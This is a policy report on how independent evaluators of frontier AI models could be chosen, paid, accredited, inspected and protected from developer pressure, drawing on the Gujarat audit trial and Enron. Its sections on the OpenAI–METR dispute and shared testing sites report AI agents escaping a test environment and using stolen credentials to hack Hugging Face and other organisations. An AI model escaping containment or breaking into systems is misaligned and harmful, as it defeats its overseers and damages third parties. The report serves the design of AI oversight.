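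*Loper Bright* hardly affects a centre that issues no binding rules, though it would matter if Congress let CAISSI license evaluators and write regulations for them. *Slaughter* is the bigger obstacle because it undermines the obvious remedy of barring the president from firing the centre's head. The Federation of American Scientists proposes instead that accredited private auditors do the testing and a federal clearinghouse oversee them. That would give politicians less direct control over the tests, but a president could still put pressure on the clearinghouse.

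Moving the centre to another department would give it limited protection from political control, because the head of that department would also answer to the president. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War and State, since the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth.

UK AISI publishes openly although it is inside a ministry and has close links to the prime minister. Ministers have so far let it publish, which may be easier for them because most of the models it criticises are American. A damaging report on a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, would be a harder test of its independence.

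A duty to publish is the most useful safeguard because it addresses what officials are known to have done and doesn't depend on who runs the centre. Congress could require CAISSI to publish its scores within 60 days of a model's release, and to give a congressional committee anything it withheld and explain why. The lawsuit over the testing framework shows why the deadline matters. The administration has a general legal duty to disclose records, but Protect Democracy is still waiting for the important ones.

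Joint testing would add some protection, because a second government would hold the same results and could publish them itself. UK AISI and CAISI have already tested Kimi K3 jointly. But UK AISI needs developers' consent to test unreleased American models, and the White House could ask the developers to refuse.

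## Uneven rigour when developers choose and pay their evaluators

The federal draft and the White House Accord both let developers choose and pay their evaluators. Although a president can't dismiss a private evaluator, the developer can, so a strict evaluator risks losing the work.

### How standards fall

A developer can ask several evaluators what they would test and hire the one with the narrowest plan. Stricter evaluators lose the contract and may never find out why. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope, does the testing and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for a broader endorsement. Every sentence in such a report could be true, so the developer doesn't have to ask for a false one.

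Evaluators of advanced AI also have few possible clients. According to Brundage and colleagues, a common rule of thumb in other kinds of auditing is that a firm's independence is in doubt once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator paid equally by six leading developers would get about 17% of its income from each. So even a specialist that worked for every possible client would break the rule, unless it also had other kinds of work.

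Evaluators that charge nothing still need early access to the next model, which the developer can usually refuse. Developers and evaluators also negotiate their contracts in private, including the terms on what the evaluator may publish. If an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or agreed not to disclose its findings.

Finally, buyers struggle to recognise good work. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". A developer gains little by paying for a month of careful testing if customers can't distinguish it from a week of hurried testing. Careful evaluators then have to test less thoroughly or lose business to those that do.

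Some evaluators stay strict even though the client pays. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their own networks, and a tester who finds nothing isn't much use to them. Brundage and colleagues cite this as evidence that testers can attack a system as an enemy would and still work well with its owner. But these clients want to find flaws, as does a developer that wants to fix its model before launch. A developer that needs a certificate to satisfy a regulator wants to pass, and it may use the same evaluator for both jobs.

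### What it takes to deter a false pass

Suppose a model has failed an evaluator's tests, and the evaluator expects to earn $5 million from its developer over the next few years. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs about $1 million, so this would pay for about five. If the evaluator reports the failure, the developer will leave. If the evaluator passes the model, it keeps the $5 million but runs a 5% risk of being found out.

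An evaluator that cares only about money will pass the model if $5 million is more than 0.05 × *P*, where *P* is everything it would lose if caught. To deter it, *P* has to exceed $5 million ÷ 0.05, or $100 million.

A small evaluator worth $20 million can't lose more than that through a fine or the loss of its licence, so a $100 million penalty would deter it no more than a $20 million one. If a false pass protects $5 million, the chance of discovery has to be above 25% to make the false pass unprofitable. A government therefore does better to raise the chance of discovery than to keep raising fines. It could also stop developers from dropping an evaluator after a bad report, so that an honest report wouldn't put the $5 million at risk.

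This calculation is too cynical about many evaluators, who do the work because they worry about AI and wouldn't sell a false pass at any price. It also assumes that the evaluator knows the model failed. An evaluator who stops testing a week early, believing the model is fine, doesn't expect to be punished, so a penalty won't deter her.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether incentives corrupt outside auditors comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Originally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked fairly strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

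Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly put about half in the new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
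- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, then about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' pollution readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

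Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants in the old system, which the auditors there weren't expecting. Those auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but the colleges found that only 56% were.

The auditors reported airborne particle readings just inside the limit, at between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, for 73% of plants. The colleges found only 19% in that range. Many auditors had apparently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Some may never have taken samples, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile factory.

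Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The gap between their reports and the colleges' findings shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28% and reports that Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015.

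Some audit firms in Gujarat worked in both systems at once, and their reports were much more truthful under the new system's incentives. This counts against psychologists' argument that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

The trial doesn't show that changing who pays would be enough. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't measure the effects of most of them separately, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They think the parts depend on one another. An auditor whose work wasn't checked could take both the higher fee and a bribe, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients if auditors weren't assigned at random.

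Gujarat also had two advantages that AI regulators may lack. Its regulator punished polluters severely, cutting off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the study in the year before the trial. Accuracy was easy to define, because two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. But two honest evaluators can get very different scores from the same AI model, as the Singaporean and Korean institutes did, so a mismatch is weaker evidence of cheating.

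### Enron, credit ratings and the Boeing 737 MAX

People who distrust client-paid auditors often cite three American scandals, which support the argument to different degrees.

Enron was an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, according to Brundage and colleagues. A strict audit therefore put all $52 million at risk, and the consulting meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design. The scandal put Andersen out of business, so even that risk had not kept it strict. But nearly every large American company pays its own auditor, and very few collapse as Enron did. The case is better evidence against auditors consulting for their clients than against clients paying their auditors.

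Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake. Another study, of a single agency, found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Both studies suggest that leniency grows with the money involved. Neither was a randomised trial, though, so other differences between the companies or teams could explain part of the gap.

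The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In surveys of the Boeing employees who did this work, 39% said they felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The case is a warning about developers checking themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about outside evaluators. An outside firm might have resisted the pressure, or it might have known too little about the aircraft to notice the fault.

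### What AI evaluators can see and say

Nobody has run a trial like Gujarat's on AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues reviewed how outside testing worked at the end of 2025, using published research and their own experience. Several of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work firsthand, but their employers would also benefit from more demand for outside testing.

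Research has found that most evaluators get the same access to a model as ordinary users. The few that get early access rarely have it for more than a few weeks before launch, and they almost never see training data or even basic documents about how the developer trained the model.

Ordinary access can be unreliable too. Developers sometimes update a model during a test, which can invalidate the earlier results. They also sometimes switch to a weaker version without telling anyone when their servers are busy. Some limit how many questions an evaluator can send. Developers often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions.

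Public reports contain little detail. A developer's safety report may mention that outsiders tested a model but not name them or explain what they did. Brundage and colleagues say that Google DeepMind typically doesn't name its outside testers. By some analyses, developers' reporting has worsened over time.

Evaluators also have far less money, staff and computing power than the developers' own teams. The score at which a model fails is often unclear, so evaluators can easily be lenient without anyone being able to show that they ignored a standard.

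These weaknesses don't prove that evaluators are biased, since an honest evaluator with five days and no documents would also produce a weak test. Brundage and colleagues say that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access. This is plausible but hasn't been measured, and secret contracts would make it hard to measure.

Some developers and evaluators have done better. METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with evaluators. In December 2025 METR, AVERI, SecureBio and several others founded the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard prohibits payment that depends on the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that this rule helps less than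 it seems to, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring in the next contract.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), to help readers tell a quick check from a thorough one. The costs in the table are Brundage and colleagues' own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
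|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with some extras such as its chain of thought; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; differences between written policy and practice |
| AAL-2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; interviews with staff; records of safety decisions | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
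| AAL-3 | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring system |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for situations such as an arms-control treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat.

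The levels would make it harder to present three weeks of testing as a full investigation. But if the auditor states its own level, a lenient firm could do AAL-1 work and call it AAL-2, so somebody would still have to check the stated level.

The payment rules are also weakest at the levels where auditors know least. The developer may pay for the audit at levels below AAL-3, and somebody else must pay from AAL-3 upwards. At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. In the audits that are possible now, the developer can therefore pay the auditor and also supply much of the evidence.

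### The dispute over OpenAI and METR

An evaluator that turns down a developer's money can still depend on the developer's staff. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

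On 9 October OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave few details. Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that the three researchers had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

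The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warns that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety.

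Outsiders can't yet tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have broken a rule that was too strict for METR to do its work properly. Neither account suggests that METR softened its report, which came out more than a month before the firings became public. The firings are more likely to harm future investigations, because employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously.

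METR accepts no funding from AI companies, so a different way of paying evaluators wouldn't have prevented this dispute. Legal protection for staff who talk to evaluators might help. Congress strengthened aviation whistleblower protections after the 737 MAX crashes, and it could do something similar for AI developers' employees, though it would have to decide which secrets they may share.

### What critics and audit firms want

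Even an honest audit achieves little if it tests for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the main ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires employers to get outside audits of AI hiring tools. The advocacy group says the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, so an employer that decides its software merely informs a manager may not hire an auditor at all. The law is therefore good evidence that honest auditors aren't enough when employers can decide for themselves whether they need an audit, though it does little to show that auditors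 go easy on the clients who pay them.

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 people who work on AI auditing, standards and training what the field needs. Most agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience managing risk. They disagreed about how to apply those skills and who should certify auditors. Some worried that formal standards would limit what auditors look at. Groves and colleagues conclude that the field needs an agreed scope and strong professional ethics, and that accreditation alone won't solve its problems.

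They also define independence more strictly than most people in the debate. They call an auditor a "third party" only if it has no contract with the company it audits, and otherwise a "second party". By that definition, much of what developers call third-party testing is second-party testing, and so is an audit by a licensed evaluator the developer hired.

Some audit firms are themselves asking for rules. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the White House Accord doesn't say who may conduct an audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and outside review of auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules protect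 careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

These firms would profit from the rules they propose. Schellman already sells accredited AI audits, and a requirement for accreditation would bring it customers and keep some competitors out. But they are probably right about undercutting, since the going price in Gujarat was too low to pay for an honest audit.

Another problem is that clients often help decide what counts as a good result. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she works this out with the client every time because the field has no clear standards. This makes sense when the client is a car company worried about distracted drivers, since it knows its product better than she does. It would be much riskier for a chemical-weapons test, where a developer could argue for a definition of "good" that its model already meets.

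### How far a government benchmark would help

A government benchmark would solve Chowdhury's problem for the tests it covers. Developers couldn't negotiate the questions or the pass mark, or choose an evaluator with an easier test.

Fixed rules weren't enough to prevent misreporting in Gujarat. The state had already decided which pollutants to measure, set the limits and given auditors a standard reporting form, but auditors under the old system still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. The rules did make cheating easier to detect, because the colleges could measure the same pollutants in the same places.

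A government could check AI scores in the same way, but it should check more than 20% of them. At that rate, an evaluator that tested four models a year would have none of its scores checked in about 41% of years (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). For automated benchmarks, a government could afford to rerun every test. Checking twelve models a year would cost at most $240,000, at the $7,000–20,000 per model estimated earlier. If that caught 90% of false passes, the penalty needed to outweigh the loss of a $5 million client would fall from $100 million to about $5.6 million.

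This works much less well for tests that measure the most a model can do. A lenient evaluator can report a low score without falsifying anything, by trying fewer prompts and giving the model fewer attempts. To find out whether the model could do more, the government would have to repeat the search with a better team, which could take as much work as the original investigation.

A benchmark also can't show whether a developer follows its own safety rules, or whether its staff feel free to talk to investigators. A developer might use a good official score as a reason to refuse a deeper audit. If it agreed to one, it could still choose a lenient auditor, unless someone else chose the auditor.

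## How shared testing infrastructure could be built and paid for

If developers shouldn't choose their own evaluators, another body has to choose them. That body needs a list of competent evaluators, money to pay them, a safe way to let them test unreleased models, and a way to check their work. Evaluators could also share software and secret test questions instead of each building their own. Singapore and Britain have started on parts of this.

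### A clearinghouse between developers and evaluators

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal body called the Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse. It would accredit auditors and decide which developers each one audits. It would also collect a fee from developers that opt in and use the money to support auditors, including new firms.

The steps below show how one audit might work. The opt-in fee, accreditation and neutral assignment come from the Federation's proposal. The rules on drafts and reports come from Brundage and colleagues, and the other details are invented.

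1. A developer opts in and pays its fee to the clearinghouse, so no evaluator receives money from the developer.
2. The clearinghouse takes its list of accredited evaluators and removes any that lack the right skills or have a conflict of interest.
3. It draws lots among the rest.
4. The developer gives the chosen evaluator access to the model, and the evaluator runs its tests.
5. The developer reads a draft and can correct factual errors. The evaluator records any objections and its answers to them.
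6. The clearinghouse pays the evaluator whatever the result. The developer's board gets the full report, and the public gets a summary of what the evaluator examined, how thoroughly, and what it concluded.

If evaluators were assigned at random, an evaluator could report a failure without losing its next job. Random assignment was one of several changes that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors report more truthfully.

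Developers will want a right to object to an evaluator, for example one that has leaked secrets before. The clearinghouse should make them give a reason and decide for itself whether the reason is good enough, because a right to reject evaluators without a reason would make it easier to get a lenient one. If one of ten evaluators on the list is lenient, a developer that has to accept the first draw has a 10% chance of getting it. Being able to reject one draw without giving a reason raises that chance to 20%. With only two evaluators on the list, it raises the chance from 50% to 100%. Very short lists are likely for the most dangerous subjects, such as virology, because few people can write or run a good test.

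A bigger weakness is that developers can stay out. A developer that expects an embarrassing report has good reason to stay out unless joining brings it something valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before they buy AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. That would give many developers a reason to join, but not those that sell nothing to governments.

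### Deciding who is competent

Singapore already accredits evaluators. The AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of the country's technology and media regulator, announced its AI Tester Accreditation Programme in May 2026 (Roy Choudhury, 2026, *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms*). It launched the programme on 14 October and named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

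According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors look at five things:

- whether the firm can competently perform the particular tests it offers, judged against published guidelines
- its track record and its commitment to doing business in Singapore
- its finances
- whether it has the staff and systems to do the work
- whether it really does the kind of business it describes

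Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months, after which a firm must reapply and meet any new requirements. It covers only the kinds of test a firm has shown it can do, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) explains. The foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe, and that a test result doesn't cover later updates.

The scheme is for firms that test applications built on generative AI, such as a company's chatbot, so it offers little evidence about testing the most advanced models for weapons risks. None of its five criteria concerns a firm's independence from its clients. A customer can use the list to avoid incompetent evaluators but can still pick the most lenient firm on it.

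The British government considered accrediting AI assurance firms, which check whether AI systems are trustworthy, and decided it was too early. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 of these firms in the UK. They employed about 12,500 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The government thinks that contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to using AI fall. But independent evaluators are a fairly small part of the market, so these figures overstate how many there are.

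The roadmap compares three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. Certifying or registering professionals is the roadmap's preferred option for now. A consortium will write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assurance professionals need, and a certificate or register may follow. The government is also setting up an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, and planned to take the first applications in spring 2026.

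The government had several reasons for not certifying processes yet. Experts haven't settled on the best methods, so a certificate could suggest agreement that doesn't exist, and a firm might hesitate to improve a method after getting it certified. Certification is also slow and expensive. Under an international scheme for security products, it took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. The government didn't accredit firms either, because it thought their services varied too much for one set of requirements.

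Singapore addresses that last point reasonably well by accrediting firms for particular services. Britain's approach also does little about incentives. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had plenty of qualified accountants, but a certificate wouldn't have made it easier for them to report unwelcome findings to Enron.

Accreditation can also shut out small evaluators. *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a section of a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, warns that very strict credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. It suggests that openness about methods may be the most important check on quality. Fees needn't be a serious obstacle, since IEEE, an engineering association, charges new lead assessors $999 a year for a licence under its AI ethics programme. A university team of three virologists would find it harder to prove that it was financially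 stable and could take on work all year than to pay such a fee.

Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by offering several tiers of accreditation, with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit. The three virologists could then write and run the biology tests while a larger firm managed the contract and took responsibility for the report.

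The other danger is that a checklist would keep outdated methods in use. Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* argues that the standard will make results easier to reproduce and compare. It probably will, but Brundage and colleagues point out that standards traditionally take years to update, while AI can change within months. An accreditor could require evaluators to justify their methods and keep full records without telling them which methods to use. At each yearly renewal, it could check whether those methods still work.

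### Inspecting the evaluators

Even a competent evaluator can do careless work after it is accredited. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would set standards, accredit evaluators, inspect their work and punish serious failures. The government would approve the standards, but the nonprofit could pay higher salaries than a government agency.

Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the Enron scandal. Under the Act's basic schedule, the board inspects accounting firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and look for conclusions the evidence doesn't support. The board publishes a report on each inspection, but it keeps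 criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration, which stops the firm from auditing public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves the board's standards and budget and can overturn its penalties.

For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an inspector could have a second evaluator repeat an audit with the same access. This would catch more than reading the first evaluator's files, which can't show what that evaluator would have found with good prompts it never tried. The inspector could afford to do this only for a sample of audits.

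Inspection can catch bad work no matter who chose the evaluator, but a developer could still look for the most lenient firm that passes inspection. A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators neutrally prevents that, but it doesn't make them work harder. A government could use both, preferably in separate organisations, because each bad audit exposed by a clearinghouse that also did the inspecting would show that it had accredited or assigned the wrong evaluator.

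NTIA's *Financial Assurance* describes the American accounting system as relatively effective, though not beyond criticism, and lists PCAOB-style boards among the ideas that AI policy could borrow. But such a board can be weakened without being abolished. In 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*.

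The new five-year plan of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) directs enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*. That may be a sensible use of limited staff in accounting, where losses are common. An AI inspector that copied the plan would ignore nearly every carelessly run test for weapons risks, because a missed danger usually causes no damage until somebody exploits it.

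Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove an AI inspector's board members, and funding it from several sources, to make it harder for one government to capture. People from outside both AI and auditing would hold a significant share of the seats, to limit either industry's influence. An American president couldn't then replace the whole board, but he could still persuade Congress to stop recognising the inspector's accreditations. Congress might also never agree to give foreign governments a say over who audits American companies.

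### Shared software and secret questions

UK AISI's Inspect is probably the most useful existing piece of shared infrastructure. It is open-source, so anyone can use, read and change the code. Inspect divides a test into a dataset of questions, a "solver" that prompts the model and runs its tools, and a "scorer" that marks the answers. Two evaluators can use the same dataset and scorer while each writes a solver that suits the model. This fits the government testing network's advice to standardise scoring but be cautious about standardising prompts.

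Sharing software can make bugs harder to notice, though. Singapore found the bug in its maths test only because the American and British teams got higher scores. If all three teams had used Singapore's software, they would probably have got the same wrong score. A clearinghouse could recommend Inspect for most tests and pay for an occasional check with different software.

The clearinghouse could also keep a bank of secret questions. If the bank held 2,000 questions, the clearinghouse could give evaluators a random 200 for each model. A developer that released two models a year would then see at most 400 questions in that year, or a fifth of the bank, instead of the whole test the first time. The clearinghouse would have to adjust the scores, since some sets of 200 would be harder than others.

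Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest adding a "canary" to the test, which is distinctive text that appears nowhere else. If a later model can complete the text, its developer has probably trained it on the test, perhaps by accident. A canary can't prove that a developer kept its promise, because the developer could find the text and remove it.

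### Letting evaluators in safely

The UK government reports that evaluators often struggle to get information about the systems they check. Companies worry about trade secrets, and they may also share too little because nobody has settled what evaluators need. The British consortium will therefore list the information required for each type of assurance. Europe's Code of Practice goes further by expecting developers of the most advanced models, those that could pose systemic risks, to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

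For very sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods from other industries, such as letting a few members of the audit team read documents at the developer's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents the developer won't show to outsiders, but the evaluator would need a reason to trust the summaries.

A secure enclave, an area of a computer chip whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner, can protect the developer's and the evaluator's secrets during a test. The developer puts in an encrypted model, the evaluator puts in encrypted questions, and only the results they have agreed to release come out. OpenMined, a nonprofit, makes free software for analysing data that the analyst isn't allowed to see. NIST's blind-data testbed has a similar aim, but both sides have to trust NIST with their secrets.

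Enclaves suit fixed questions much better than open-ended investigations. If an enclave releases only the score, nobody can read the logs to spot faults or improve the prompts. Researchers have also found ways to break into several kinds of enclave, so a developer might reasonably refuse to put its best model in one that somebody else owns.

A shared testing site would make it easier to give evaluators deeper access, but it would hold several developers' models at once. Suppose thieves have a 1% chance each year of breaking into any one site. If six developers each host evaluators at their own offices, there is about a 6% chance that thieves steal at least one model (1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06). Copying all six models to a shared site adds a 1% chance of losing them all together, and the developers' own copies would still be at risk. The shared site's true risk could well be higher, because holding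 several models would make it a more attractive target.

The models are also a danger to the site. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape, Anthropic, Meta and Google said that their agents had hacked other organisations too. An agent that escaped inside a shared site might reach a competitor's model or the bank of secret questions. The safest plan is probably to share the software and questions widely, leave each model with its developer, and use a shared site only for tests that the developer must not see. Staff there could bring in one model at a time and delete it afterwards.

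Singapore does something like this with its testing sandbox, which introduces companies to evaluators. Those evaluators had tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the evaluator always runs the tests, on its own systems or the client's, and the results stay confidential. This arrangement avoids creating a single target for thieves, but outsiders learn nothing about any particular application.

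### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for a developer to pay its chosen evaluator directly, but this creates the conflict of interest that a clearinghouse is meant to remove. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

**Public grants** let evaluators work without developers' money but leave them dependent on politicians and yearly budgets. Grants suit work that no developer would choose to buy, such as writing new tests of whether AI models can help people make weapons.

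**Philanthropic funding** can start quickly. AVERI, the institute that promotes frontier audits, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to employ 14 people for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*. The target is about $464,000 per person per year, so supporting 200 people at the same rate would take about $93 million a year. Donors can also have interests of their own. One of AVERI's donors is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that could benefit if audits became common. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members who worry about AI. Developers can easily use such ties to dismiss an evaluator's results, even though the ties aren't evidence that the results are wrong.

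**Insurance** would give insurers a financial reason to assess AI risk accurately. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their risk assessments. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion. If the yearly chance of a full claim is 1 in 1,000, the insurer should expect to pay an average of $1 million a year, but if the chance is 1 in 100, that rises to $10 million. The insurer would therefore be willing to spend $1 million to find out which estimate is right.

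But the insurer loses at most $1 billion even if the catastrophe costs $100 billion, so it has too little reason to investigate the worst dangers. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to everyday risks from using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

**A pooled fund** would collect money from many developers and use it to pay evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run the fund, partly because competitors that pool money could face antitrust problems. Industry and civil society would advise it, and evaluators would need a record of red-teaming and good internal security to qualify. The plan's precedent is the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially ran.

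### A levy of $30 million

Suppose six developers with a combined $200 billion of AI revenue each release two major models a year and share the cost of testing them through a levy. The budget uses cost estimates from earlier sections and assumes that testing one model costs about as much as a moderately thorough audit.

- $12 million for evaluations of 12 models, at $1 million each
- $3 million for second evaluators to repeat three of them
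- $7 million for 20 staff to accredit, assign and inspect evaluators
- $3.7 million for replacing old tests
- $3.4 million for renting 128 advanced chips
- $0.9 million in reserve

The total is $30 million, or 0.015% of the developers' AI revenue. The table shows what two of the developers would pay under three ways of dividing the total.

| How the levy is divided | Large developer: $80 billion in revenue, two models | Small developer: $500 million in revenue, two models |
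|---|---|---|
| Equally | $5 million | $5 million |
| By revenue | $12 million | $75,000 |
| Half by number of models, half by revenue | $8.5 million | $2.5 million |

An equal levy would take 1% of the small developer's revenue, which might matter to a company that is losing money. A levy proportional to revenue would be fairer to small developers, but the large developer would then supply 40% of the budget. That is far above the 10–15% of total fees from one client at which an auditor's independence comes into doubt. If the large developer could leave at any time, every evaluator would know that it had considerable power over the clearinghouse.

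A voluntary levy could also collapse if some developers left. If three of the six did, the cost of evaluations would halve to $7.5 million, but the other $15 million in costs would stay the same. Under equal shares, each remaining developer would pay $7.5 million instead of $5 million, which would give it a reason to leave too.

The PCAOB doesn't have this problem because federal law makes public companies and brokers pay for it. Its 2027 budget is $350 million, subject to the SEC's approval. That pays only for oversight, because companies still choose and pay their own auditors. A compulsory AI levy could pay for both oversight and the evaluations themselves, and could cost less than a tenth as much because there are so few developers to test.

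### What can start without a new law

Most of these components can start as voluntary schemes or contracts. A law mainly adds the power to bind developers that do not want to take part.

| Component | Possible now | What a law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Voluntary schemes like Singapore's | A ban on audits by unaccredited firms |
| Assignment | Contracts in which developers accept whichever evaluator a nonprofit picks | A duty to accept the evaluator |
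| Funding | Donations, existing grants and a voluntary pooled fund | A compulsory levy or compulsory insurance |
| Access | Contracts with standard terms | Power to demand access |
| Software and secret questions | Inspect and a shared question bank | Very little |
| Inspection | Repeat audits and published ratings of evaluators | Fines and the power to stop a firm working |

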